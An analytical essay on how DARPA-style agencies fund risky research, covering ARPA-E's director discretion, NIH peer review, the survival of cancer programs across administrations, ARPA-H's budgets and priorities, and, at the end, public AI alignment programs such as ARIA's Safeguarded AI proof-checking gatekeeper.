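DARPA invested in RNA vaccines before anyone had brought one to market. In 2011 it backed the German company CureVac and its partners with $33.1 million, and in 2013 it awarded Moderna up to $25 million. CureVac's first Covid-19 vaccine was only about 48 percent effective in its main trial, and the company abandoned it, while Moderna's worked extremely well. A portfolio of risky projects is supposed to produce roughly this mix of failure and great success.

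But DARPA was one of several funders. Moderna's vaccine relied on a chemical change to RNA that Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman developed at the University of Pennsylvania, partly with NIH money. It also relied on a stabilized form of the virus's spike protein, which NIH scientists designed with university colleagues.

In a 2023 article in the BMJ, a medical journal, Hussain Lalani and colleagues traced $337 million of American public investment in mRNA vaccine technology before the pandemic. The Defense Department, DARPA's parent, provided $72 million, or 21 percent. NIH provided $116 million, and BARDA, the HHS agency that prepares for medical emergencies, provided $148 million. During the pandemic, the government spent about $29 billion on buying doses.

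The vaccines are therefore good evidence for backing risky companies early, but they are equally good evidence for NIH grants and for government promises to buy products that work. ARPA-H can back risky companies early, but it has no power to promise that the government will buy their products.

### What ARPA-E's managers chose

ARPA-E has outside experts score every full proposal, but its program directors can overrule them. The head of the agency nearly always accepts a director's recommendation. The scores show which proposals the reviewers would have picked, and Goldstein and Kearney used them in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (2024) to compare selection by reviewers with selection by program directors.

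One study covered 1,216 proposals that ARPA-E received between 2009 and 2015 for programs on particular technical problems. About three reviewers typically scored each proposal from 1 to 5 on its likely impact, technical merit, team qualifications and management plan. ARPA-E selected 31 percent of the proposals.

One of these programs aimed to cut the cost of batteries for electric cars to $250 per kilowatt-hour, when a typical battery system cost $800 to $1,200. It received 74 full proposals and funded nine. If reviewers had made the decision, the nine with the highest average scores would have won. Goldstein and Kearney call any winner from outside this top group "promoted", because it was funded on the director's judgment. For each program, they set the size of the top group to the number of proposals funded.

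ARPA-E spent $393 million on the 165 projects that had finished by the end of 2015, and 55 percent of them were promoted. If the directors had ignored the reviewers, the share would have been closer to 69 percent. An extra point on the average score raised a proposal's chance of selection by 19 percentage points, compared with the 47 points it would have added under a strict ranking.

ARPA-E's directors were more likely to fund a proposal with scores of, for example, 5, 3 and 1 than one that got 3 from every reviewer, although both average 3. A high score from one reviewer helped a proposal, and once Goldstein and Kearney accounted for that, a low score from another made no clear difference. Directors also favored proposals that reviewers had called "creative" over others with the same average score. However, only about 2 percent of reviews used the word, and it was one of 15 that the researchers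 tested, so this result could easily be weaker in another sample.

Gina Kolata complained in 2009 that review panels shut out unusual ideas. ARPA-E's record suggests that managers with the power to let such ideas in will use it, though some use it more than others. The National Academies committee, using an earlier version of the data, found that the share of projects chosen despite low scores ranged from about 30 percent in one program to 91 percent in another.

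### Did the promoted projects do worse?

Goldstein and Kearney looked for a scientific paper, a patent application, or what they call market engagement, such as private investment, a new company or a product for sale, as early signs of progress. They compared promoted projects with others in the same program, adjusting for award size and organization type. The last column of the table shows 95 percent confidence intervals for the differences, calculated from the paper's standard errors.

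| Early result | Share of all projects | Estimated difference for promoted projects | Range consistent with the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one paper | 45% | −6 points | −20 to +9 |
| At least one patent application | 42% | +3 points | −20 to +25 |
| Market engagement | 32% | +3 points | −14 to +20 |
| Any of the three | 75% | +4 points | −10 to +18 |
| All three | 8% | −2 points | −16 to +13 |

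The estimated differences are small, but their ranges are too wide to support Goldstein and Kearney's conclusion that promoted projects performed equally well. Promoted projects could have been 20 percentage points less likely to lead to a patent application, or 25 points more likely, and a study of 165 projects might not have detected it. When the researchers defined promotion by a proposal's lowest score instead of its average, promoted projects were 14 points less likely to produce a patent application. That was one of only two clear differences in 15 comparisons, so it may be due to chance.

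A larger gap is that nobody knows how the rejected proposals would have turned out. Each project that directors promoted took the place of one the reviewers preferred, and many of the displaced projects were probably never carried out because they lacked ARPA-E's money. The study compares two groups of projects that directors liked, so it does not test whether directors choose better projects than reviewers do.

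The measures also don't suit the agency's purpose. ARPA-E takes risks in the hope that a few projects will change how the country produces or uses energy, and a paper or patent application is little evidence of that. Goldstein and Kearney think promoted projects could include more failures and more great successes even if they do no better on average, but this would take decades to see. Their results would also look much the same if the reviewers' doubts had been wrong and the promoted projects had never been especially risky.

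The National Academies assessment is not independent confirmation, because Goldstein and Kearney did the analysis for it as consultants. Their 2024 working paper, which has not been peer reviewed, grew out of that work. Kearney also discloses that he is an investor with a firm that supports some ARPA-E companies. The committee made a stronger claim in its summary than in its detailed chapter. In the chapter, which better describes what was known in 2017, it said that there were too few completed projects for a regression analysis and only that it had seen no evidence of poorer outcomes. In the summary, it claimed "strong and consistent evidence" that the selected projects could do at least as well as those a stricter process would have chosen.

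### How well NIH's reviewers predict results

If peer review scores told a funder nothing, overruling them would cost nothing. But Danielle Li and Leila Agha found in 2015 that they do contain information, at least at NIH. They examined nearly thirty years of NIH's standard R01 grants and asked whether projects with better scores went on to produce more. The National Academies committee gives their main result. Among funded grants, a score one standard deviation worse went with:

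- 7 percent fewer publications
- 15 percent fewer citations
- 19 percent fewer high-impact publications
- 14 percent fewer patents that built on the work

Li and Agha adjusted for each applicant's publications, past grants, institution and career stage, because a famous scientist might get good scores and many citations whatever she proposes. The scores still predicted results, so the reviewers had learned something from the proposal itself.

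Ferric Fang and colleagues reexamined the same grants in 2016 and found that scores predicted results for the very best-ranked proposals but not for most of the grants NIH funded. Michael Lauer and colleagues found no link between scores and productivity at one NIH institute after adjusting for grant size. These findings could both be true if panels are good at recognizing a few outstanding proposals but poor at ranking the rest. In that case, a funder would be wise to trust the panel on its favorites and use another method for the many proposals just below them. ARPA-E's directors do something similar, since they tend to agree with high scores but not to reject proposals because of low ones.

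All these NIH studies have a problem similar to the ARPA-E study's, because they can follow only grants that won funding. They also measure success largely by citations, and the scientists who like a proposal may resemble those who later cite the papers. A panel could therefore predict citations well and still miss the unusual work that ARPA-H is supposed to fund.

The best evidence that it misses such work comes from a trial in which Kevin Boudreau and colleagues randomly assigned reviewers to research proposals. The reviewers gave lower scores to highly novel ideas and to ideas close to their own specialty. The second finding is a concern for ARPA-H as well as NIH, because a program manager usually knows her subject very well and might judge proposals in it just as harshly.

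Some evidence from hiring also counts against managers' discretion. Mitchell Hoffman and colleagues found that employees whom managers hired despite low test scores left sooner than those who scored higher. Choosing research is a different task, and a research manager may know more than a test can measure, but the managers in that study presumably also believed they had seen something the scores missed.

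### Ending projects is rarer than the reputation suggests

According to the National Academies committee, the ARPA-E law gives program directors the power and the duty to recommend ending projects that fall short. Every quarter, a director meets with each team and rates its work green, yellow or red. A red rating means the team has missed an important go/no-go milestone and may not recover.

About 39 percent of projects were rated red in at least one quarter, yet ARPA-E had ended only 25 of 440 completed projects early, or about 6 percent. The rate was similar in 2014, when Physics Today's *ARPA–E, a success by some measures, remains fragile* reported 18 terminations among 362 projects. Two designers of ARPA-H said that ordinary federal research grants are "almost never" ended early. ARPA-E's rate is higher than that, but still low.

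Directors much more often changed the plan. They added or deleted milestones in at least 45 percent of projects, and the true figure is higher because ARPA-E's database missed changes to existing milestones. The average project also gained half a year and $200,000. Many of these changes were probably sensible, since a team would waste the rest of its money if it continued to spend it on a target that an experiment had shown to be physically out of reach. But lowering a target to spare a favorite team would look the same in the database, because ARPA-E did not systematically record why milestones changed. ARPA-H could avoid this problem by publishing the reason for each change.

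Goldstein and Kearney (2020) found in *Know when to fold 'em* that directors reacted more strongly to poor performance than to good performance, and that projects which lost time or money had produced fewer early results than others that ended up the same size. This suggests that the directors mostly cut back the right projects. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a team that loses part of its budget halfway through will have more trouble finishing its work than one that planned for a small budget from the start.

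ARPA-E's experience with short terms for managers is also encouraging. Its program directors serve three years, most projects last two or three, and 70 percent of projects changed directors at least once. The National Academies committee expected these changes to cause trouble but found no link between a change of director and a project's ratings or its chance of early termination. ARPA-H's managers also serve three-year terms, which are a safeguard against favoritism, and the resulting loss of continuity may do little harm.

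### More patents, but no clear advantage in business

By 2017, about half of ARPA-E's projects had led to published research, 13 percent had obtained patents, and a quarter of the teams or technologies had received further funding. The committee judged that the agency was "not failing and is not in need of reform". It did not compare ARPA-E's benefits with its costs because it considered this impossible with the data available. It also had only about three years of completed projects to examine.

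Anna Goldstein, Claudia Doblinger, Erin Baker and Laura Díaz Anadón came closer to a fair test in a 2020 study. They followed 25 start-ups that won ARPA-E money in 2010 and compared them with companies that ARPA-E had rejected, companies funded by a related government program, and other clean energy start-ups. They measured innovation by patents, and business success by venture capital, survival, and whether the start-up was acquired or went public.

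ARPA-E's companies clearly led all the comparison groups in patents. They also did better in business than the rejected applicants, but not detectably better than other clean energy start-ups. Rejected applicants are a doubtful comparison, because ARPA-E presumably chose the more promising companies, which might have done better even without its money. With only 25 companies, the study could also have missed a moderate advantage in business. Still, if ARPA-E's support had brought companies all the way to market, one would expect some sign of it within ten years.

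In Physics Today's *ARPA–E can't reach the promised land alone*, an ARPA-E spokesperson objected that the study left out companies that grew out of university projects. That is a reasonable objection to the study's estimate of ARPA-E's total effect, but it doesn't explain why the companies ARPA-E funded directly had no clear advantage over their peers.

Energy may be an unusually hard market. Goldstein told Federal News Network that clean energy companies differ greatly from the Silicon Valley model of a start-up that raises venture capital and disrupts an industry. New equipment has to compete with power plants that last for decades, and proving that it works is very expensive. Medical companies instead face long clinical trials and then have to persuade insurers to pay.

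ARPA-E has staff who help teams prepare for the market. The National Academies committee found that academics valued this advice but some established companies did not find it helpful, and it suggested making full marketing plans optional. The surgery program at ARPA-H requires every team to plan for hospital use from its first months, which probably suits the program's leaders, who are mostly from universities.

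Sometimes another part of government can take over the funding. In 2010 ARPA-E began a program on capturing carbon dioxide from power plants, and the Energy Department's fossil fuel office later funded three of the program's 15 projects. NIH could do the same for ARPA-H's research, but it does not buy finished devices.

ARPA-E's supporters now cite larger totals. Granted AI's *ARPA-E Survives 57 Percent Cut, Loses $110 Million* counts more than 1,500 projects since 2009 and over $12 billion in later private investment in the companies involved. The investment shows that investors were interested, but a few companies could account for most of it, and some of the money would have come without ARPA-E. The total would be much more informative alongside results for a comparison group. In 2017 the committee recommended that the agency follow its teams for at least ten years after their funding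 ended.

### HSARPA and the value of a separate budget

HSARPA shows how easily a parent department can absorb an agency modeled on DARPA. The Homeland Security Act of 2002 created a fund for HSARPA to administer and authorized $500 million for the fund in the first year. But Congress placed HSARPA inside the Department of Homeland Security's Science and Technology Directorate, whose head was also responsible for other research and had shorter-term needs to meet.

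The directorate did not give HSARPA control of its own budget, so its managers depended on other officials for money. Managers who must ask a colleague to fund each program can't take risks the colleague dislikes, even if they are formally free to do so. In 2006 a new head of the directorate reorganized it into divisions by subject, such as explosives and border security. These divisions took over most of the research, while HSARPA continued under the same name with a small share of the work.

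ARPA-H is better protected than HSARPA was because it reports directly to the HHS Secretary and has a separate budget request. HSARPA's history is a reason to take that request seriously, which the government did not do in ARPA-H's first year.

A separate budget can also make an agency a target for cuts. ARPA-E reports directly to the Energy Secretary, yet its managers have had to plan for the possibility that Congress would give them nothing the next year. They set aside the full cost of a project at the start, which protects the teams but leaves less money for new ideas. According to Granted AI, the Trump administration proposed cutting the agency's budget from $460 million to $200 million in fiscal 2026, and Congress settled on about $350 million. DARPA has rarely had to worry about its survival, which is one reason it can stay with a subject for decades.

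### Which cancer problems suit the model

In *Funding Breakthrough Research*, first released in 2018, Goldstein and Kearney, with Pierre Azoulay of MIT and Erica Fuchs of Carnegie Mellon, set three conditions for using this kind of agency. The research should serve a definite mission. The technology should be early on its "S-curve", the usual path on which performance improves slowly, then quickly, and then levels off. The ordinary system for turning ideas into products should be working badly, so that promising ideas go undeveloped.

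Detecting leftover cancer during surgery meets all three conditions fairly well. The mission is to remove the whole tumor in one operation, and a pathologist can check the result within days. Scientists understand how light interacts with tissue and can make tumors glow, but nobody has built a scanner that is fast and accurate enough for an ordinary operating room. The work needs surgeons, optical engineers and programmers, and a university department seldom has all three. A company would have to pay for years of development before knowing whether hospitals would buy the device. A manager can write targets for such a scanner, as ARPA-H has done, and stop paying teams that miss them.

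Cancer cells that have spread to another organ can lie dormant for years before they start to grow. Finding out why is just as important a mission, since most cancer deaths come from cancer that has spread. But researchers don't yet know which of many possible signals wakes the cells, or whether the answer is the same in different cancers. The problem fails the second condition because there is no device or drug whose performance could be improved. A manager could demand a list of signals by month 24, and the teams would produce one, but she would have no good way to tell whether it was right.

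Research on dormant cells could eventually produce a drug target, and the problem might then suit ARPA-H. The conditions apply to a problem at a particular time, not to a whole disease. So Sol Spiegelman's objection in 1971, that nobody yet knew the laws behind cancer, is still useful to a program manager, who has to ask whether scientists know enough about this one problem for a deadline to be meaningful.

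### Funding people instead of projects

For the second kind of problem, the main alternative to an ordinary grant is to choose a scientist and let her decide what to study, as the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private charity, does. It now appoints investigators for seven years at a time. In the 1990s, the period covered by the best-known study, terms were five years. The institute let investigators change direction and was lenient at the first review if early work had failed. NIH grants are usually shorter and pay for a project that the scientist has described in advance.

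In *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso compared 73 scientists whom Howard Hughes had appointed in the mid-1990s with 393 others who had won prestigious early-career awards but mostly relied on NIH. They weighted the second group so that its earlier record resembled that of the first. After appointment, the Howard Hughes investigators published an estimated 39 percent more papers than expected, and nearly twice as many that ranked among the most cited 1 percent. They also published more papers that did worse than any of their earlier ones, as one would expect of people taking bigger risks.

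This is stronger evidence for taking risks than anything from ARPA-E, because it shows both more failures and more great successes. But Howard Hughes picked these scientists because it expected great things of them, and its judges may have seen promise that publication records don't capture. The appointment also brings money and prestige. And NIH might not get the same results by extending these terms to thousands of less exceptional scientists.

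The result is also a problem for go/no-go milestones. In Manso's theory, which the National Academies committee discussed in its assessment of ARPA-E, strict rules for ending weak work are good for steadily improving a known technology. People searching for something new need time and permission to fail early, because the threat of losing funding pushes them toward safe experiments. ARPA-H asks its teams for new ideas but threatens to stop funding them after two years. This threat may be useful for a team building a scanner, since a team that can't image a small specimen by then is unlikely to manage a large one. But a laboratory studying dormant cancer cells would have good reason to choose the experiment most likely to give a clear answer by month 24, even if it taught them little.

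## What survived the changes of president in 2017, 2021 and 2025

Cancer research takes several presidencies to reach patients, and the White House has changed parties three times since 2016. In such a change, a research program can lose its name, money, staff or research agenda while keeping the others. What survived has depended heavily on which parts of each initiative were written into law, how Congress funded it, and whether anyone besides the president supported it.

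| Initiative | Basis in law | Money | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House task force (2016) and Cancer Cabinet (2022) | None | No research budget | Each ended with its president's term |
| Moonshot research at NCI | Cures Act | $1.8 billion on a fixed schedule | Continued under both parties; dedicated money ended in 2023 |
| Biden Cancer Initiative | Private charity | Donations | Suspended its work in 2019 |
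| BRAIN Initiative and All of Us | Cures Act and regular NIH budget | Fixed installments through 2026, plus yearly appropriations | Lost the installments in 2027 |
| Childhood Cancer Data Initiative | Yearly appropriations | $50 million a year at first | Biden kept it and Trump enlarged it |
| ARPA-H | Its own law | $1.5 billion a year, by yearly vote | Kept its budget but changed its leaders and priorities |

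### Most of the Moonshot's money came under Trump

President Obama created the 2016 task force by memorandum, and it ended when he left office in January 2017. The research program at the National Cancer Institute (NCI) continued because Congress had put it in the Cures Act a month earlier. The appropriations laws for fiscal 2018 to 2021, all of which President Trump signed, released $1.09 billion of the program's $1.8 billion, or about 60 percent.

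The Moonshot also had support that did not depend on Biden. Both parties had voted for the Cures Act, and cancer centers and patient groups across the country wanted the research to continue. Trump would have gained little by opposing it, since the law reserved the money for cancer.

Biden tried to continue the rest of the task force's work through a charity, the Biden Cancer Initiative, which opened in 2017 under Greg Simon, the task force's former director. It tried to persuade companies, hospitals and other charities to share data and make it easier for patients to join trials, but did not fund research itself. Biden and his wife left its board in April 2019, when he began his campaign for president, and it suspended its work that July. Its main asset had been the access to executives that Biden had as a former vice president, and it had no endowment or legal duty to keep it going without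 him.

In 2022, Biden again relied on a body that no law required to meet, the Cancer Cabinet, and Trump did not continue it in 2025. The goal of halving the cancer death rate by 2047 still exists on paper, but no White House office is responsible for it. NCI, by contrast, used leftover Moonshot money to continue its projects after Trump's return, and kept reporting on them under the Moonshot name.

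### BRAIN and All of Us after the Cures Act

The Cures Act's fixed schedule also protected two other Obama projects. The BRAIN Initiative develops tools for recording and mapping the activity of brain cells. All of Us, the main part of the Precision Medicine Initiative, is collecting health records and DNA from at least a million volunteers. Unlike the Moonshot, both had installments through fiscal 2026. They also received money from NIH's regular budget.

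The Act's installments for BRAIN and precision medicine were very uneven. BRAIN received $450 million in 2023 but only $172 million in 2024 and $91 million in 2025. The 2024 drop alone was larger than the Moonshot's whole final installment, and it reduced BRAIN's total budget by about 40 percent. Precision medicine's installment fell from $419 million in 2023 to $31 million in 2026. These cuts came from the schedule Congress wrote in 2016, not from any president, and Congress did not fully replace the money when they took effect.

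BRAIN's scheduled Cures Act funding partly recovered in 2026, rising to $195 million. FABBS's *Senate Advances Budgets for Health and Education Agencies* (2025) describes a Senate plan to split that sum equally between NIH's institutes for neurological disorders and for mental health. The schedule ended after that year, and House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education, and Related Agencies* confirms that the House bill for fiscal 2027 contains no Cures Act money for either project.

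The same bill would raise the neurological institute's budget by $62 million and NCI's by $110 million. These increases could help former Cures Act projects, but the institutes would have to choose them over other research, as happened with the Moonshot after 2023. A fixed funding schedule protects programs well against a hostile president, but the protection ends on a known date, and the supporters of all these programs failed to get Congress to renew it in time.

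### A childhood cancer program both parties kept

The Childhood Cancer Data Initiative has done better than the Moonshot despite having less legal protection. Trump proposed it in his 2019 State of the Union address, asking for $500 million over ten years, and Congress began funding it at $50 million a year. Cancer is rare in children, so even a large hospital may see only a few cases of a particular type. The initiative gathers records from many hospitals so that researchers have enough cases to study.

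Biden kept the initiative, although it began under Trump. In September 2025 Trump signed an executive order on using artificial intelligence against childhood cancer, and his administration said it would double the initiative's yearly budget to $100 million.

The data initiative surely survived partly because few politicians want to vote against children with cancer, and parents' groups and charities had been lobbying both parties for years. Their influence also shows in the Senate's draft for fiscal 2027, which includes $35 million for the Childhood Cancer STAR Act, a separate research law from 2018, according to WWNR Radio's *Capito Announces Proposed $110 Million for West Virginia Projects*. The initiative was also cheap and was never named after a politician. Its yearly appropriations could have ended at any time, but supporters had no deadline for winning a new law.

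ARPA-H is now paying for its own data network, PCX, to connect scans, tissue slides, genetic data and other records of children with cancer. ARPA-H calls this "the first pediatric data network", which is hard to reconcile with the NCI initiative that has been collecting such data for years. The two could complement each other if PCX concentrates on getting records to doctors during treatment and NCI on research. But GAO warned about this kind of overlap in 2024, and the data would be harder to combine if the two networks used different formats.

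### Eight months without a permanent director

ARPA-H had more legal protection than any White House office, but that protection did not extend to its director. The Trump administration dismissed the director, Renee Wegrzyn, in February 2025, well before her four-year term was up. Jason Roos was acting director until Alicia Jackson took office on October 20.

Jackson was a conventional choice. She spent six years at DARPA, where she became deputy director of the biological technologies office, and then founded two health companies, according to Fierce Biotech's *ARPA-H director eyes future beyond vaccines, 'winning the biotech race' against China*. Wegrzyn also came from DARPA, so the change of president did not bring in a director with a different idea of how such an agency should work. Jackson told Fierce Biotech that program managers are the "most important people here", and that she had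 about 30 in January 2026 and hoped to add up to 20 more.

ARPA-H's chief data officer had also left before Jackson arrived, after disagreeing with the administration's decision to cancel $500 million of research on mRNA vaccines. BARDA, another part of the health department, had been funding that research, so the decision did not cut ARPA-H's budget. *ARPA-H Emerges As Top Longevity Agency Amid Funding And Staffing Fluctuations* (Chun, 2026) reports that ARPA-H laid off at least 15 employees, more than a tenth of its staff, in early February 2026, the same week that Congress gave the agency another $1.5 billion.

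### The president asks and Congress decides

The layoffs happened without a budget cut. The table shows ARPA-H's budget over time, in millions of dollars. The figures come from ARPA-H, except the House committee's figure for 2027, which comes from Research!America's *Engagement Influences the Outcome*.

| Fiscal year | President's request | House | Senate | Appropriated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 6,500 | 3,000 | 2,400 | 1,000 |
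| 2023 | 5,000 | 2,750 | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| 2024 | 2,500 | 500 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 2025 | 1,500 | 500 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 2026 | 945 | 945 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 2027 | 945 | 1,500 (committee) | Pending | Pending |

ARPA-H's appropriation has stayed at $1.5 billion since 2023 under two presidents, although inflation has reduced what it buys. Biden repeatedly asked for more than Congress would give, until his last request, which sought no increase. Trump then asked for a 37 percent cut, which Congress also rejected.

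The Senate did the most to protect ARPA-H. The Republican-controlled House proposed $500 million for both 2024 and 2025, which would have cut the agency's budget by two-thirds. The law authorizes the same amount for 2026 and 2027, so Congress has been appropriating three times the authorized sum. In the 1970s, by contrast, the cancer program received less than its authorized amount.

For fiscal 2026, the House accepted Trump's proposed budget for ARPA-H, but Congress did not adopt it in the final law. In June 2026, the House committee rejected his request of $945 million for 2027, in a bill that passed with only Republican votes. Keeping ARPA-H at $1.5 billion no longer seems to depend on which party is in power.

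Congress had not settled the 2027 budget by early December 2026. A stopgap law was holding spending largely at the previous year's levels until December 11 (Akin 2026, *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame*). The House had passed three of the twelve annual spending bills and the Senate none. On November 16 the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) had released a draft covering the health department, but members expected to need another stopgap. Senator Mike Rounds, a committee member, thought it would last until February or March (Trapnell 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*). On December 3 the Senate majority leader took a first step toward attaching a stopgap to the annual defense policy bill (Rosenberg and Rainey 2026, *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*).

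ARPA-H will probably benefit from the delay. A stopgap keeps its funding at about the old rate, and Democrats won control of Congress in November. Patty Murray, who is set to lead the Senate committee next year, co-wrote the Senate bill that helped shape the agency in 2022.

An appropriation doesn't guarantee that the agency will spend the money. Akin expects Murray and her House counterpart, Rosa DeLauro, to seek limits on "pocket rescissions", in which a president asks Congress to cancel money so late in the fiscal year that it expires before Congress has to answer. ARPA-H is more exposed to this than most agencies because it commits its money slowly. Whatever is left of its 2025 appropriation expires in September 2027.

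### New headings for old programs

Chun describes ARPA-H as having turned from cancer and other hard medical problems toward chronic disease and artificial intelligence. The agency used to sort its work under four general headings, such as "Scalable Solutions" and "Resilient Systems". In its latest request, ARPA-H has five, and ties them to Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s "Make America Healthy Again" agenda:

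- chronic disease
- American manufacturing and rural access to care
- preventing people from becoming patients
- the security and efficiency of health care
- American leadership in new health technology

Cancer is not one of the five new headings, but many of the programs under them are old ones. The eye transplant, joint repair and heart printing projects are now listed under American leadership, and hospital cybersecurity is under security. A program on aging that began in December 2024, the month before Biden left office, is now a leading example of prevention. An artificial intelligence program for heart disease appears under both chronic disease and manufacturing, which suggests that the agency fitted the headings to the programs as much as the other way around.

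Cancer also remains part of ARPA-H's work. The agency lists a program that would train patients' immune systems to attack cancer from inside the body, and it expects to start another on radiotherapy meant to work against all cancers. Many people count cancer as a chronic disease, so some of the shift is a change of label. An agency that needs a new administration's support has good reason to describe its existing work in that administration's terms, and doing so may have saved several programs.

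ARPA-H did end three programs in 2025, on hospital cybersecurity, artificial intelligence for medical imaging, and preventive care. The preventive care program, HEROES, was meant to pay organizations for measured improvements in the health of a whole region. The agency still has other work on hospital cybersecurity, and preventing disease is now one of its five priorities, so a program's subject evidently didn't decide whether it survived.

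Three cancellations are few for an agency that has launched more than two dozen programs. Without the reasons and the test results, outsiders cannot tell whether the three programs had missed their milestones or the new leaders disliked them.

ARPA-H is also looking for ways to recover some of its investment when a federally funded invention succeeds. This would address the complaint that taxpayers pay for research and then pay again for the product, but it could deter companies, which already face the risk that the agency will stop paying them after the first phase.

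### Antibodies instead of vaccines

The clearest sign of the new politics is how ARPA-H talks about vaccines. Jackson told Fierce Biotech that, because of other technologies, people might one day wonder why they had ever argued about vaccines. She pointed to monoclonal antibodies, laboratory-made versions of the proteins the immune system uses to recognize a virus. One already protects infants against a common lung infection for about five months, and she wants to make such protection last longer. The agency is offering Vanderbilt University Medical Center up to $30 million to design antibodies with artificial intelligence.

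Anna Durbin, who directs an immunization research center at Johns Hopkins, accepted that antibodies could work for flu, which already requires a new shot every year. But antibodies don't teach the immune system to remember a virus, so patients would need repeated doses against measles or polio, where a vaccine gives long-lasting protection. Antibodies also cost far more. Durbin is right that they can't replace most childhood vaccines today, and Jackson did not claim they could.

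Longer-lasting antibodies are still a reasonable subject for ARPA-H, since they would help people who can't be vaccinated. The Vanderbilt project is also part of a $204 million effort to find new viral antigens, the parts of a virus that the immune system recognizes. Antigens are useful for designing both vaccines and antibodies, so a later administration could use the results for either. A decision not to study vaccines at all because the health secretary distrusts them would be hard to defend.

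### The same tools stop weak work and unwelcome work

The freedom that lets ARPA-H's program managers back unusual ideas also makes the agency easier for a new president to redirect.

The president can replace the director immediately, and the director hires managers and approves their programs. Managers serve three-year terms, so a president who appoints a director in the first year can expect every manager's first term to end before the next election. These short terms guard against favoritism, but they also let each administration choose most of the managers without firing anyone.

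Staged payment has a similar side effect. It works well for dropping a scanner that doesn't work, but new leaders could use it just as easily to drop a good scanner they don't care about. The surgery program's flexible targets make this even easier.

In its budget request, ARPA-H says it avoids "pre-allocating resources to specific research areas" and follows its managers' expertise. It also says that managers design programs that "align with administration priorities", and it reserves some of its money for ideas from Kennedy's commission on chronic disease. It doesn't try to reconcile these statements. A manager can follow both her expertise and the administration's priorities if her best idea happens to fit them. If it doesn't, she may never be hired, which would leave no canceled program as evidence.

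Peer review slows this kind of redirection but does not prevent it. In 2025 NIH ended hundreds of grants on subjects the administration disfavored, although panels of scientists had approved them. Rock-Torcivia (2026) reports in *House puts $48.8 billion toward biomedical research, cuts CDC by $1 billion* that the White House budget office has since proposed a rule that would give political appointees the final decision on grants and make peer review advisory. Research!America, which lobbies for medical research, objected to replacing scientific judgment with political judgment and "changing that judgment every four years".

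The budget office's rule would let political appointees overrule reviewers. ARPA-E already treats its reviewers' scores as advice, but this has not made it a political agency because technical experts overrule the reviewers. The administration had to propose the budget office's rule in public, invite comments and face a fight with Congress, where DeLauro wants any budget deal to block it. The administration needed no new rule to change ARPA-H's priorities. Experts selected by a political appointee still choose that agency's projects.

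### The case for letting a president redirect it

There is a good argument that none of this is a flaw. ARPA-H spends public money, and voters are entitled to a say in what it is for. Biden used the agency for his own priority by making its early program on surgery part of the Moonshot, and few people who welcomed that called it interference. Trump and Kennedy have the same right to prefer chronic disease, which by the agency's figures affects about 60 percent of Americans. Congress reserved the Moonshot's money for cancer but chose not to do the same with ARPA-H's.

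NIH's budget is also about thirty times as large as ARPA-H's, so scientists whose subjects fall out of favor at ARPA-H can apply to NIH instead. Some turnover in subjects is healthy, because a new director with no attachment to old programs can more easily ask whether any of them has become an end in itself, as Norton Zinder's committee said of the virus program.

This argument is convincing for new programs but much weaker for those already under way. The surgery program runs for five years, and any program longer than a presidential term will face at least one presidential election. If teams expect a new president to cancel their work whatever its results, the best ones will be less willing to join, and companies will hesitate to invest their own money. A president can change what the agency starts next and still let running programs continue as long as they meet their targets.

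The argument also applies better to choosing research problems than to judging the answers. Voters can reasonably decide that chronic disease deserves more attention than cancer, but a vote can't settle whether an antibody protects as well as a vaccine. An elected government may set research priorities openly, but if it hires managers for their willingness to reach a particular scientific conclusion, it loses the independent judgment it created the agency to provide.

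## Designing a public agency for AI alignment research

The British and US governments already fund AI alignment research. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which borrows much from DARPA, runs a program managed by a director. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, awards grants. DARPA is preparing a series of one-year university projects with the National Science Foundation and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's main office for testing AI models.

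| | Safeguarded AI | Alignment Project | AI Forge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run by | ARIA | UK AI Security Institute | DARPA and partners |
| Money | £59 million | £27 million | Up to $1.5 million per project in the first cycle |
| Who chooses | Program director | Expert reviewers and a board | Council of government agencies |
| Timing | Mid-2024 to end of 2027 | First awards in February 2026 | 12 months per project |
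| Progress | Changed its goal in 2025–26 | 60 projects under way | No active projects by late August 2026 |

In their published plans, the people running these programs draw lessons from DARPA's earlier work, not from cancer research, so none of them has endorsed the analogies to cancer below.

### Safeguarded AI and its change of plan

ARIA's first plan was to put powerful AI systems behind a "gatekeeper". Engineers would describe a system, such as a power grid, mathematically and state what must never happen to it. An AI model would propose a way of running the grid, along with a proof that it would stay within those limits. A small trusted program would check the proof, and nobody would act on the proposal unless the proof passed.

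The plan relies on proofs that can be much easier to check than to find. An AI model might search for a function that assigns a number to every state of the grid, with every dangerous state above 100. If the grid starts below 100 and no permitted step can take it past 100, it can never reach a dangerous state. The checker only has to confirm those facts. But the guarantee applies to the mathematical description of the grid, so it is worth little if the engineers described the grid wrongly or forgot a danger.

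ARIA had set aside £18 million for machine learning research to adapt AI models to this work. In late 2025 it stopped the competition for this funding shortly before applications closed. David Dalrymple, who directed the program at the time, wrote in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He thought he would probably have chosen none of the applicants, because he now expected ordinary commercial models to have many of the same abilities soon.

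ARIA moved the money to software tools that help AI agents write and check proofs. Nora Ammann succeeded Dalrymple and published a plan, *Safeguarded AI*, in May 2026. It gives a second reason for the change: countries had become less likely to agree on gatekeepers in time. ARIA also canceled a planned round of projects on physical systems such as power grids. It had assumed that developers might not release the most dangerous AI openly, but Ammann concedes in the plan that events disproved this.

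The program now concentrates on cybersecurity. Its call for proposals, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), has one track for teams that build and verify security-critical software and another for teams that try to break it. There is good evidence the basic method works, because DARPA's HACMS program used it a decade ago to protect real machines, including a manned helicopter, from hired attackers. Writing the proofs took so much expert labor that few people could afford to copy it, and ARIA hopes AI will lower the cost.

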